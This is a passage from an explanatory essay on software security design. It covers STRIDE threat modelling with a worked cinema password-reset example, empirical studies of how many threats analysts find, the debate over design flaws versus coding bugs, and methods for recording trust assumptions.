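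Next, the team goes through the diagram and considers only the threats that tend to affect each kind of element. External entities get spoofing and repudiation. Data stores and data flows get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes get all six. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard derived these pairings from weaknesses that people had already reported in real products. For a diagram with e external entities, p processes, s data stores and f data flows, the number of pairs to consider is

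2e + 6p + 3(s + f)

The method depends on a good diagram, and Hernan and colleagues give some rules for drawing one. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. A process must carry data from a user to a disk. Everything on the far side of a trust boundary should appear as an external entity, because an attacker there can ignore the software that the designers supplied. In their example, a system collects sales figures in a database, and the first diagram showed nobody reading the database because the customer had not mentioned that part. The reader could be an attacker, even if a designer considers them out of scope.

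Threat modelling became compulsory at Microsoft. Howard wrote in CODE Magazine that the company did not consider a product's design complete without a threat model.

Shostack later reduced the whole activity to four questions, developed between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends the exact wording of its four questions. "Working on" limits the analysis to what the team is changing, whereas "building" would invite people to reopen every old decision. "What can go wrong?" allows answers that do not fit STRIDE. The third question, "What are we going to do about it?", allows the team to drop the feature or accept the risk instead of fixing the problem.

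### A password reset, worked through

Suppose the cinema chain lets customers keep prepaid vouchers in their online accounts. Customers who forget their password can set a new one by answering two questions chosen at sign-up: their mother's maiden name and their first school. OWASP gives this kind of account recovery as an example of insecure design. A team could find the flaw as follows.

The diagram has one external entity, the customer, who uses a browser. It has one process, the reset service, and one data store, the account database. Four data flows connect them:

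1. The customer sends the service a username, two answers and a new password.
2. The service sends the customer the questions and the result.
3. The database sends the service the stored questions and answers.
4. The service sends the database the new password.

A trust boundary separates the customer from the service, and flows 1 and 2 cross it. The answers first reach the database at sign-up, a step that belongs on another diagram. With one external entity, one process, one store and four flows, the team has 2 + 6 + 3 × 5 = 23 pairs to consider. Many of the flow pairs have the same result, so the table combines them.

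| Element | Threat | What could go wrong | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Spoofing | Somebody else answers the questions | Replace the questions |
| Customer | Repudiation | A customer spends the vouchers, then blames a stranger | Record the time and network address of every reset |
| Reset service | Spoofing | A copy of the page collects people's answers | A certificate that proves the site's identity |
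| Reset service | Tampering | Text typed as an answer alters a database command | Keep users' text separate from commands |
| Reset service | Repudiation | Staff cannot establish which resets took place | A log that the service can add to but not erase |
| Reset service | Information disclosure | Error messages reveal which usernames exist | The same message for every failure |
| Reset service | Denial of service | A script floods the service with requests | A limit on requests from each network address |
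| Reset service | Elevation of privilege | An attacker skips the questions and calls the last step directly | A check on the server that each step is complete |
| Database | Tampering | An employee changes a customer's answers | Permission to write only for the services that need it |
| Database | Information disclosure | A thief copies the answers and uses them on other sites | Stop storing answers |
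| Database | Denial of service | The database fills up or fails | Spare capacity and backups |
| Flows 1 and 2 | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Somebody on the network alters, reads or blocks messages | Encryption, and acceptance that some blocking will happen |
| Flows 3 and 4 | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Somebody inside the company's network does the same | Encryption if the database is on another machine |

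Most of these threats have routine controls, but spoofing, in the first row, does not. A hurried team might list security questions as the control. Kohnfelder and Garg's description of spoofing gives them a reason to reconsider, because it includes an attacker who has obtained "the user's personal information" and could use it to answer those questions.

In Jackson's scheme, the requirement R is that only an account's owner can set its password. The specification S lets anyone who gives both answers set it. S meets R only under the assumption W that nobody but the owner knows the answers. But cousins know the maiden name, former classmates know the school, and a customer's social media page may give both.

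The team might propose a limit of three attempts per account, but the cousin needs only one. The limit also wouldn't stop somebody who doesn't care whose account they open. If a site asks only for a favourite football club, and three clubs make up 30 per cent of the answers, a script that tries those three on 10,000 accounts will open about 3,000 of them without exceeding the limit on any.

An attack tree leads to the same conclusion. Guessing the password and answering the questions are alternatives, so taking over an account is only as hard as the easier of the two. If the chain requires longer passwords, guessing becomes harder, but a sensible attacker would answer the questions instead.

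Shostack lists four responses to a threat in order of preference: redesign, use a standard control, invent a control with caution, or accept the risk. Here the team can redesign the service to send a link to the customer's registered email address. The link contains a long random number that works once and expires after fifteen minutes. The chain can then delete the answers from its database, so thieves cannot copy them.

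The new design needs a new diagram, with the email provider as an external entity and another flow across a trust boundary. This adds five pairs to the 23. The design also replaces the old assumption with a new one, that only the customer can read the mailbox. That assumption can fail if a couple shares a mailbox, or if the email provider itself resets passwords by asking for a mother's maiden name. The chain might accept that risk for cinema vouchers, but a bank probably should not.

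### Why a code scanner finds nothing

A code scanner is a program that searches source code for patterns that usually indicate a bug. A scanner could well catch one item in the table, an answer that alters a database command, because programmers tend to make that mistake in recognisable ways. The central step of the original reset gives it nothing to catch:

```
if both answers match the stored answers:
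    let the caller set a new password
```

This is what the designers intended. Ordinary tests would pass too, since the system allows a reset after a right answer and refuses one after a wrong answer. The flaw is in W, and the code contains no information about who knows a customer's mother's maiden name. Somebody could write a rule to flag every variable called "security_question", but only after recognising that such questions are a problem.

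Companies have nevertheless adopted code analysis more readily than threat modelling. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, cite a survey of 95 companies in which two thirds routinely used security-specific code analysis and about one third analysed their architectures for threats. They attribute the popularity of code analysis partly to the availability of well-known automated tools.

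### How many threats people find

Practitioners write enthusiastically about threat modelling. Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes nine months of customer engagements, each of which uncovered insecure design. But readers can't tell from such an account how much the teams missed.

The first measurements came from a Belgian university course. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the main part of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams, applying the technique to a system for publishing newspapers online. The system had no security controls and about 50 pages of documentation. The students had three lectures of two and a half hours each, a four-hour laboratory session and about ten days to finish at home.

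Two of the researchers marked the reports independently, and disagreed on fewer than 4 per cent of the 260 threats. They calculated two proportions:

precision = correct threats ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + overlooked threats)

Average precision was 0.81, so about four in five reported threats were correct. Average recall was 0.36, so teams on average missed nearly two thirds of the threats they should have found. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52.

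Spending more time did not lead to more correct threats. The teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they understood the task better. Students generally did not realise how many threats they had missed, and Scandariato and colleagues recommend that trainers warn people about this.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system with login and permission checks. Their diagrams were over three times as large. They found 0.5 threats an hour, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31. The results were not noticeably better with these checks in place, but four teams are too few for firm conclusions.

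The third-year teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all of them neglected authentication, although the researchers had explicitly asked for it. They assumed the system would know who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that were hard to guess, sessions that expired and ways for customers to check that the site was genuine. The students may have improved partly through practice, since nobody did the second round without STRIDE. Still, the exercise seems to have drawn their attention to the kind of gap found in the password reset.

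The recall figure measures how thoroughly students applied a checklist. The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in a published catalogue of threats, and counted as overlooked only the applicable entries that a team failed to mention. The figure therefore can't show whether students would have noticed a threat specific to newspapers that wasn't in the catalogue.

Tuma and Scandariato compared two versions of STRIDE in a controlled experiment. One version examines each element of the diagram separately, as in the password reset. The other examines interactions, such as a sensor sending a reading to a control box, on the theory that threats often arise between components. The researchers randomly assigned 110 master's students to 27 teams, trained them for four hours and gave them another four hours to analyse a home monitoring system.

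| | By element (14 teams) | By interaction (13 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the difference in recall was statistically significant. The documentation for the interaction version was more complicated, which may explain the result. The students had higher recall than participants in the Belgian study, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the students used a newer version of STRIDE on a different system. About 30 per cent of the reported threats were duplicates. Both groups found the work easy to learn but lengthy and tedious.

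A later experiment casts some doubt on whether the choice of version matters. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) tested 45 students and again found no significant difference in precision or productivity. This time, the teams using the per-interaction version did slightly better.

### Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command

Students analysing an unfamiliar system for a grade may do better or worse than people who work on a system every day. There is less evidence about such people. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies have examined threat modelling in practice.

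In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues ran a field study at New York City Cyber Command, the agency that defends the city government's computers. *The Battle for New York*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2018, describes the study, which involved 25 of the agency's 67 staff. None had applied a threat modelling method before. They learned one called Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. The analyst identifies the asset on which everything else depends, then what it needs to work, and then what could take those things away.

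Participants attended an hour's class, with exercises about the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and a fictional online shop. Each then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job, and took 37 minutes on average to produce a plan. The plans contained 147 measures, and participants judged that 64 per cent of these were new or would improve on existing defences. Two of the agency's leaders assessed the plans and thought that 24 of the 25 would address the threats identified, though only 16 had enough detail to carry out immediately. The researchers had included a fake plan to check that the leaders were paying attention, and the leaders rejected it.

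After 30 days, 20 participants said they regularly used the method. Over 120 days, the measures the agency adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from hijacking five privileged accounts and led staff to fix three weaknesses in public web servers. Stevens and colleagues counted only events detected by defences that participants had proposed and that covered previous blind spots, so the results are linked fairly directly to the exercise.

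However, the study had no comparison group, so twenty-five security staff might also have come up with good ideas in two hours of unstructured discussion. The participants were volunteers, and they worked on systems already in operation. The study is good evidence that structured thinking about threats can help a large organisation, but it did not test STRIDE or reviewing designs before they are built.

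### Does a late fix cost more?

Advocates often argue that threat modelling pays for itself because flaws are cheaper to fix early. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* calls security work during design "much cheaper and less risky" than adding security later, but gives no figures. Shostack compares a late change to moving concrete poured in the wrong place. For example, if one program changes its file format, every other program that reads it may have to change too.

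Others quote a multiple for the cost of fixing a problem after delivery, most famously 100. That figure goes back to Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who collected data from large projects of the 1970s and published them in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Boehm never meant it to apply everywhere, and in 2001 he and Victor Basili put the multiple for small, non-critical systems at about five.

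In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Tim Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They found that resolving an issue late did not take consistently or substantially more effort than resolving it soon after it arose. All the projects followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews, so less careful teams might have different results. But the finding rules out a fixed multiple for all software.

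Neither set of data isolates security design flaws, which could be an exception. At the design stage, the cinema chain can replace its security questions by redrawing a diagram. After launch, it has to collect and verify an email address for every customer who never gave one, and decide whether to keep the weak questions in the meantime. An implementation bug in the same service might take one programmer an afternoon to fix at either stage. Such examples make it plausible that late design changes are unusually expensive, but they don't support a figure of 100.

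### Long lists of threats

Critics complain that STRIDE produces more threats than anyone can deal with. The average diagram in the main part of Scandariato and colleagues' study had only about 14 elements, which by the formula above would give about 47 pairs of element and threat. Each pair can cover several specific threats in the catalogue, and the researchers counted an average of 214 specific threats per diagram. They estimated that one analyst would need up to 26 working days to work through every threat in the largest diagram. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) cites a case study that identified 21 challenges to using threat modelling in five agile projects, which develop software in short cycles.

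Practitioners reply that nobody should work through every threat. A team can treat similar elements as one if a single analysis covers them all, as the student teams did. Microsoft advises limiting a session to the features the team is developing, and splitting up the system if two hours are not enough. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, warns against "Admiration for the Problem", or analysing threats without looking for practical solutions.

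*Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, tested a different remedy, which is to identify valuable assets before searching for threats. It compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version that takes this approach and follows whole scenarios through the diagram. The study involved 15 participants at two automotive organisations. Both methods yielded the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. With two teams at each organisation, the result at best suggests that a team can shorten the list without losing the most important threats.

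### What a diagram can leave out

A threat that involves something missing from the diagram is easy to overlook. Gutmann's lecture slides, *Some Thoughts on Threat Modelling*, give the example of a program that opens a web page by passing an address to the browser. A diagram with one arrow from the program to the browser looks harmless, but it doesn't show where the address came from. If an attacker can supply the address, the diagram is missing a trust boundary.

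A diagram can also mislead about a whole system even when it describes each part accurately. Gutmann describes an online shop with a web server, a shop application and a database. The web server passes requests to the application, which leaves their contents unchanged to avoid misinterpreting them. The database runs the application's commands because the application is not expected to attack its own data. Each decision is reasonable, but together they let a customer send commands to the database. Tymshare's compiler had a similar problem, because its debugging feature was safe until somebody elsewhere gave the compiler a licence.

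Hernan and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They say nobody can yet show that components that each resist spoofing will still resist it when combined, and that joining systems often violates the assumptions behind each one. Their rule that data cannot come from nowhere would have exposed the missing source of the web address, but it does not help with the shop. The Manifesto recommends drawing several diagrams, because no single view is ideal.

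Shostack is wary of trying to model everything. He argues that as the view of a system grows, the people analysing it can act on a smaller share of what they find, so each team should concentrate on its own part and ideally compare notes with the others. This is sensible advice for a team with limited time, but teams would then find the shop's flaw only by comparing notes, the step they are most likely to skip when busy.

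### Flaws that are not on the list

STRIDE reflects past experience. Shostack says that the chart concentrates on the problems for which Microsoft issued updates, and that other organisations may need to change it. An attacker can also do something that is not on anyone's list. Gutmann makes the same complaint about attack trees, which would have to include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

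STRIDE would not have led a team to the flaw in the cinema's group bookings. An attacker who reserves 600 seats makes them unavailable to other customers, which one could call denial of service. But Kohnfelder and Garg's examples of that threat are crashes, full disks and overloaded processors. A team with those in mind would ask whether the booking service could go down, not whether someone could reserve too many seats, and the service stays up throughout the attack. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, observes that discussing threats often reveals requirements that nobody had stated, so a team that asked "What can go wrong?" might well discover that it wanted a limit per person.

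Even an explicit threat model may rest on an assumption that an attacker can make false. Gutmann gives the example of Henri Brialmont, who fortified Belgium in the nineteenth century on the assumption that no army could move guns of more than 210 mm calibre overland. The German arms maker Krupp built a 420 mm gun that came apart into five pieces, each lighter than an ordinary 210 mm gun, and the forts at Liège could not withstand its shells. The designers of Microsoft's first Xbox games console similarly left data unprotected on internal connections that they thought were too fast for anyone to read. Gutmann considers their assumption valid at the time, but Andrew Huang, a student at MIT, read one of the connections by running cheap hardware faster than intended.

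In its current guidance, Microsoft says that STRIDE "may miss important design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch". Shostack had found the advice to think like an attacker useless to many engineers. Microsoft revives it but makes it more concrete by telling teams to write down their security assumptions, check whether they are true and consider what happens if they are not. One of its examples is the assumption that all authenticated users have benign intent, which is close to the one that Lowe's dishonest shop exploited. Gutmann, despite his criticisms, also values data-flow diagrams as a way to document assumptions. But when Tuma and Scandariato told their student teams to record their assumptions about the home monitoring system, most wrote down few or none.

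## 2001 to 2017: the dispute over telling design flaws from coding bugs

Threat modelling takes time that a team could spend reviewing code, so its advocates have to show that it finds problems code review would miss. Gary McGraw, chief technology officer of the software security consultancy Cigital, made the best-known argument that it does. He divided security defects into bugs and flaws. Reviewers can find bugs by reading code, but they have to examine the architecture (the system's main parts and how they connect) to find flaws.

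McGraw, in *Getting Past the Bug Parade*, gives the example of the C function `gets()`, which accepts input of any length. A long enough input overruns the memory set aside for it, causing a buffer overflow. A reviewer can search the code for every use of `gets()`. But code reviews rarely reveal that a system is open to an "attacker in the middle", like the dishonest shop in Lowe's attack.

McGraw's favourite flaw in 2006 was in Windows Metafile, an image format from the late 1980s. Microsoft had deliberately let these image files contain code, which ran when a computer decoded the image. Attackers used the feature to install spyware, and *How Flawed Is Microsoft?* (McGraw, 2006) cites estimates that they compromised at least a million computers. The software did what its designers intended, so checking the code against the design would not have revealed the flaw. McGraw blamed Microsoft's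 preoccupation with bugs. His example is a good one, although he had a commercial interest in the argument because his company, Cigital, sold architectural reviews.

### Where the 50 per cent figure comes from

McGraw also maintained that bugs and flaws each account for about half of security problems. Verdon and McGraw (2004), in *Risk analysis in software design*, put the share of flaws at "roughly 50 percent". *Architectural Risk Analysis* (2006), a chapter of McGraw's book *Software Security*, gives the same figure without "roughly".

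The basis for the figure is thin. In the 2006 column, McGraw says he discussed the division many times with Michael Howard of Microsoft, and *Getting Past the Bug Parade* cites McGraw's own experience and Microsoft's. Neither article gives a count of defects or a rule for sorting them. The software vendor Lattix quotes McGraw as saying that Cigital's data showed a 60/40 split in favour of flaws, again without the counts. Williams, McGraw and Migues (2018) still repeated the figure in *Engineering Security Vulnerability Prevention, Detection, and Response*, citing only McGraw's 2006 book.

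Another consultancy, @stake, came closer to publishing evidence. In February 2002 it reported on 45 e-business applications, after its staff had reviewed code, examined designs and simulated attacks. They found nearly 500 significant defects and attributed 70 per cent to design, according to Desmond (2002), in *@stake*. Leyden (2002), in *'Penetrate and patch' e-business security is grim*, called the split somewhat controversial, because other consultants had the impression that most risks came from incorrect implementation.

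In *Top Ten Web App Sec Problems*, Jaquith (2002) defended the study on behalf of @stake but conceded that all 45 applications belonged to paying clients, who probably took more care than most. The findings were also limited to what the consultants considered worth writing down.

A more serious difficulty is that @stake and McGraw defined design flaws differently. In eWeek's *programs design is no 1 cause for flaws*, @stake's Dan Geer cites buffer overflows as a sign of bad design, because developers should have anticipated hostile input. McGraw counts them as bugs. Suppose 350 of 500 defects are design flaws by Geer's standard, and 100 of those are errors in handling input. Reclassifying those 100 as bugs cuts the share of flaws from 70 to 50 per cent. Without a shared rule, @stake's and McGraw's percentages cannot confirm or refute each other.

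### The mailing-list argument of February 2006

On 2 February 2006, the day before *Software Security* came out, McGraw posted the book's definitions of "bug" and "flaw" to the Secure Coding mailing list and invited everyone to adopt them. Subscribers were already arguing about the terms under the subject line "Bugs and flaws". Crispin Cowan of the software company Novell thought the two words were exact synonyms and the distinction was confusing jargon.

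Chris Wysopal, who had worked at @stake, thought the distinction was useful but wanted clearer names. Manufacturers refer to design defects and manufacturing defects, so Wysopal suggested "design defect" and "implementation defect" for software.

David Crocker, whose company sold tools for developing dependable software, objected that software has no manufacturing defects. Materials can be faulty and parts can wear out, but instructions execute predictably. If a car's bolt meets its specification and still breaks under a normal load, somebody specified the wrong bolt. Crocker likewise regarded coding errors as low-level design errors.

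Wysopal replied that a manufacturing defect is a departure from the design. He compared a programmer who miscalculates a length by one to a factory worker who forgets a washer. He granted that many errors made while coding are really low-level design errors, but insisted that some are simply mistakes.

Each side was right about some cases. The difference depends on whether anyone had made the relevant decision before the programmer wrote the code. If no document limits how long a login should last, the programmer who chooses the limit is designing, whereas typing 51 for a specified limit of 15 is a coding error.

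Jeff Williams, head of the consultancy Aspect Security, doubted that reviewers could always tell design flaws from coding bugs. He argued that requirements, architecture, design and code are models of the same system, and that the same problem can exist in all of them. Teams rarely update their design documents as the code changes, so Williams advised looking for architectural flaws in the code. McGraw answered that it was "just not possible" to find design flaws by staring at code.

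John Steven, McGraw's colleague at Cigital, disagreed. He had reviewed an application built with Struts, a toolkit for websites written in Java. From a single file, which defined the privileged part of the site, he could tell that the lead developer had paid too little attention to permissions when organising the application. Steven accepted that some other flaws can be found only through architectural analysis. The flaw in the cinema's password reset is one of these.

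The participants also discussed what the labels were for. Kenneth van Wyk said the practical difference was the remedy, since a couple of lines of code can often fix a bug, while a flaw may require a redesign. Steven chose the label to suit the remedy. If a problem kept recurring throughout an application, he called it a flaw and fixed it in the design. If it had an obvious quick fix, he called it a bug. When both were true, he recommended applying the quick fix and then looking for the underlying flaw, because a team told it has a "bug" may fix one instance and miss the rest.

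McGraw agreed with the critics that bugs and flaws are two ends of a "rather slippery range", but defended the separate words as a way to draw attention to architecture, which the field was neglecting. *Getting Past the Bug Parade* goes further and acknowledges that some of Cigital's custom scanning rules found defects that looked as much like flaws as like bugs. This position is reasonable, but it undermines the 50 per cent figure, because the share of flaws then depends on where somebody divides the range.

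### Ten flaws from the IEEE

In 2014 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, founded a Center for Secure Design to shift some attention from bugs to flaws. It began with a workshop for people from companies and universities. McGraw, who took part, told eWeek, for *Developers, Academia Team Up on Manual for Secure Software Design*, that the "price of admission" was to bring some real flaws. Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws*, turned the results into advice on avoiding ten mistakes:

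1. Trusting components that have not earned it.
2. Using a login mechanism that people can bypass or tamper with.
3. Failing to check what a user may do after checking who the user is.
4. Mixing data with instructions.
5. Having no consistent way to validate data.
6. Misusing cryptography.
7. Failing to identify sensitive data and decide how to handle them.
8. Forgetting how people will actually use the system.
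9. Overlooking the weaknesses that outside components bring with them.
10. Making no allowance for later changes.

The first is often trust in software that runs on the user's own machine. A designer may believe that the user interface limits what users can send. For example, the cinema's booking page might offer a menu that stops at fifteen seats, while the server doesn't check the number. A customer who sends a request directly to the server can then ask for 600.

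The second includes pages that rely on nobody knowing their address. McGraw (2023), in *Avoiding the Top Ten Software Security Flaws*, describes a tester who found two short scripts, "disable-host" and "enable-host", in an application's source code. The tester requested "disable-host" on a test system without logging in, and the whole application went down for maintenance. Requesting "enable-host" brought it back.

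The fourth covers SQL injection, in which a user's text alters a database command, as could happen in the password reset. It becomes possible when a program builds the command by joining its own text to the user's. Arce and colleagues recommend interfaces that keep commands and data separate, so that programmers do not have to remember to clean up every piece of text.

SQL injection also shows how unstable the classification is. McGraw co-wrote the IEEE list of flaws, but *Getting Past the Bug Parade* lists SQL injection as a bug, as does his 2018 article with Laurie Williams and Migues. Both choices make sense, because each unsafe command is a bug that a programmer can fix in a minute, but letting hundreds of programmers assemble commands by hand is a design decision that will keep producing such bugs. Jeff Williams had described this situation, in which a single problem exists at several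 levels.

### Measuring architectural weaknesses

The IEEE list was based on experience and gave no frequencies. Joanna Santos, Mehdi Mirakhorli and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology tried to supply evidence. They first published their catalogue in 2017 as *A Catalog of Security Architecture Weaknesses*. *An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities*, by Santos, Tarrit and colleagues, gives a fuller account.

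They started from 18 "security tactics", which are standard design solutions such as authenticating users or encrypting data. Of the 1,004 entries in MITRE's CWE at the time, 727 described actual weaknesses and the rest grouped other entries. The researchers searched the 727 for keywords related to the tactics, then read every entry to catch any the search had missed. An entry qualified if the weakness involved a tactic in one of three ways.

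| Kind | What went wrong | Example | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The design lacks a tactic it needs | Two parties exchange keys without proving who they are | 45 |
| Commission | The designers chose an unsuitable tactic | A system identifies users by network address, which attackers can forge | 36 |
| Realization | Programmers implemented a suitable tactic incorrectly | A website starts a new login session without cancelling the old one | 143 |

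The researchers give the total as 223, but these counts add up to 224. MITRE added the catalogue to its website as a separate view of the CWE.

Nearly two thirds of the entries therefore involve sound designs that programmers implemented wrongly. Only 81 of the 727 entries (11 per cent) concern a missing or unsuitable tactic. This division is debatable. One of the researchers' examples of incorrect implementation is a website that records a successful login by storing the value "1" in a cookie, a small file in the user's browser. The developers assumed that users could not change the cookie, but an attacker can set it to "1". Crocker would presumably have called that a low-level design error.

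Santos and colleagues next examined published vulnerabilities in three large programs: Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser; the interpreter for the PHP programming language; and the email program Thunderbird. They collected 2,386 vulnerabilities reported up to January 2016 and discarded those that were invalid or that they could not trace to a public record.

| | Analysed | Involved a security tactic | Share |
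|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 949 | 403 | 42.5% |
| PHP | 163 | 63 | 38.7% |
| Thunderbird | 668 | 255 | 38.2% |

These shares are not directly comparable with McGraw's half because they include realization weaknesses, which the researchers found to be the majority of the common types. The share of design flaws in McGraw's sense was probably well below 40 per cent. The most common type, with 200 cases, was improper input validation, the category that Geer and McGraw would have classified differently. A later study of industrial control systems traced 62.86 per cent of vulnerability disclosures to an architectural cause, according to its abstract on the research site CPS-VO, and improper input validation was again the most common type.

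In *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities Related to Architectural Security Tactics*, Santos, Peruma and colleagues also compared the size of the repairs. In Thunderbird, fixing a vulnerability that involved a tactic changed 113 lines of code on average, compared with 93 for other vulnerabilities, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Chromium and PHP showed no significant difference, and the number of files changed did not differ significantly in any of the three projects. These results give little support to the idea that architectural problems need bigger repairs. But they are not a fair test of van Wyk's view, because most of these vulnerabilities needed better code rather than a new design.

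The catalogue also provides some evidence on whether people can agree about such classifications. Four people sorted the 727 entries independently and disagreed on 84, so they were unanimous on 88 per cent. If each had assigned a random 31 per cent of entries to the catalogue, all four would have agreed on about 24 per cent (0.31⁴ + 0.69⁴ ≈ 0.24). For the vulnerabilities in the three programs, two experts' joint verdict matched a classification based mainly on CWE labels in 88 to 93 per cent of cases.

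That is good agreement on whether a weakness involves a security tactic. Telling a flaw from a bug also requires distinguishing omission and commission from realization, and Santos and colleagues give no separate agreement figure for that step. A direct test would have several people label the same vulnerabilities as flaws or bugs before they confer.

### A missing permission check

Two of the vulnerabilities that Santos and colleagues describe show how hard that choice can be. Both concern the same-origin policy, a rule that stops a script from one website from reading another website's data. In 2012, while fixing an unrelated defect, Thunderbird's developers removed some calls to the function that enforces the policy. In 2015, Chromium's developers misunderstood what should happen when a page requests audio from another site and never called the check, so an attacker could read the audio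 and send it elsewhere.

Both programs lacked much the same code and needed much the same repair. Thunderbird's case is clearly a bug, because the check had been there and nobody had decided to remove it. Chromium's is less clear. The researchers count it as faulty implementation because the browser had adopted the policy, but the developers misunderstood what the feature should do. DelGrosso (2015), in *Why Code Reviews and Pen Tests Are Not Enough*, lists missing security controls under design flaws. In his 2023 slides, McGraw calls forgetting to authenticate a user the easiest flaw in the world. As with the limit missing from the cinema's phone app, whether a missing check is a bug or a design flaw depends on whether the specification required it. When the specification is out of date or nobody wrote one, a reviewer may be unable to tell.

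The dispute did not settle the boundary between design flaws and coding bugs, and McGraw's claim that flaws need separate work proved only partly correct. Laurie Williams, McGraw and Migues listed 16 practices that companies use to detect vulnerabilities, and five of them, including penetration testing, detect both bugs and flaws. But Microsoft could not have learned from any amount of code review that images should not contain code, so examining the design is still necessary.

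Applied to a missing permission check, Steven's advice is to restore the check and then look for other missing ones, which works whether the omission is a design flaw or a coding bug. If several are missing, the design probably relies on every programmer to remember them. Santos and colleagues found Chromium and Thunderbird developers discussing a deeper repair, moving scattered origin checks to one central place. That would bring the programs closer to meeting Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor, that the system always invokes it.

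## From 2003: methods for finding and recording assumptions

A reviewer who cannot find out what the designers decided usually cannot find out what they assumed either. Code contains the permission checks that programmers wrote, but the belief that made another check seem unnecessary may exist only in somebody's memory. De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, writes that most design assumptions are either lost or end up "hidden between the lines of our codes".

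People also overlook their own assumptions. In an air traffic control project, Haley and colleagues found that experts sometimes failed to question something's behaviour because it had always behaved that way. Outsiders were more likely to ask "why is that?" at odd times, and the experts then discussed the matter readily. *An Exploratory Study on Automatic Identification of Assumptions* (2024) notes that a valid assumption can become invalid during development, as happened with Tymshare's compiler, so even a written assumption can go out of date.

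### Trust assumptions

In 2003 Charles Haley and three colleagues at the Open University in Britain began to publish a way of recording assumptions as part of the argument that a system is secure. They call a decision to rely on some part of the world a trust assumption. *Using trust assumptions with security requirements* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of an organisation whose computers must run for at least eight hours after a power failure. The analyst adds backup generators, so the argument now depends on the manufacturer not having left attackers a way to switch them off. The analyst can investigate the manufacturer, then its suppliers, and so on without end, or can record that the organisation trusts the manufacturer and stop there.

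Most analysts don't notice when they stop looking for assumptions. Few consider the compiler, for example, although Ken Thompson showed in a 1983 lecture that the danger Anderson had raised was real.

For each trust assumption the analyst records six things. In one of their examples, a company puts kiosks around its building that display staff phone numbers, which only employees may see. Passwords would cost too much or annoy people, so the company relies on the guards at the entrance. The record would contain:

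- **Who or what the assumption concerns:** the people using the kiosks.
- **Effect:** it narrows them from anybody to employees.
- **Explanation:** only employees can enter the building freely.
- **Precondition:** the building has a working security system.
- **Justification:** professional guards check everyone, and accompany any visitor.
- **Requirement it serves:** only employees see the numbers.

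If the company later rents a floor to another firm, somebody can look up which requirement depended on the guards.

The 2008 paper by Haley and colleagues fits these records into a "satisfaction argument" with two parts. The outer argument is a formal proof, like Jackson's deduction of R from W and S. The inner arguments are informal, and give reasons to believe each premise along with "rebuttals", ways it could be false. In the personnel application from the first section, once the designers have added a login check, the proof needs the premise that anybody with valid credentials works in human resources (HR). One rebuttal is that a member of HR is dishonest. An analyst who leaves it unanswered implicitly assumes that everyone in HR is honest. The analyst can instead add a function, such as an email to the HR director whenever somebody uses HR credentials from outside the department.

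They tried the method on a British project that was considering whether air traffic controllers could rely on positions broadcast by the aircraft themselves. The proof was short, but the inner arguments produced twelve rebuttals. One was that an aircraft could deliberately report a false position, which the project considered an unacceptable terrorism risk. The analysts proposed calculating each transmitter's position from the times at which its signal reached several receivers. This brought three new rebuttals: the transmitter might be in a different aircraft or even a car, several transmitters together could imitate one at a false position, and somebody could disturb the receivers' clocks. Ordinary radar would counter all three, but the project was considering whether the broadcasts could be a primary source of positions.

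Some participants saw no use in the proof and wanted to go straight to the inner arguments. Haley and colleagues respond that the proof supplies the premises that people then have to question. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the analysts would have found the same problems without a proof.

A case study in the 2005 paper shows more clearly how writing down an assumption lets analysts check it. Haley and colleagues examined Secure Electronic Transaction, a specification for credit card payments over the internet. The customer's software encrypts the card details so that they can pass through the merchant to a payment gateway, and the analysts wrote down the assumption that the merchant cannot read them. They then found from the documents alone that this was false, because the specified sequence of messages allowed the gateway to send the details back to the merchant.

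Without it, the customer has to trust every merchant to store the details securely and its staff not to reveal them. No analyst could check all those merchants. Haley and colleagues therefore questioned whether the customer's side of the system was worth building, since it offered little more than the encrypted web connections that shops already used.

### Anti-goals

Van Lamsweerde's *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (2004) starts from what an attacker wants, whereas a trust assumption starts from something the defender believes. The analyst negates one of the system's goals to get an "anti-goal", then works out how somebody could achieve it.

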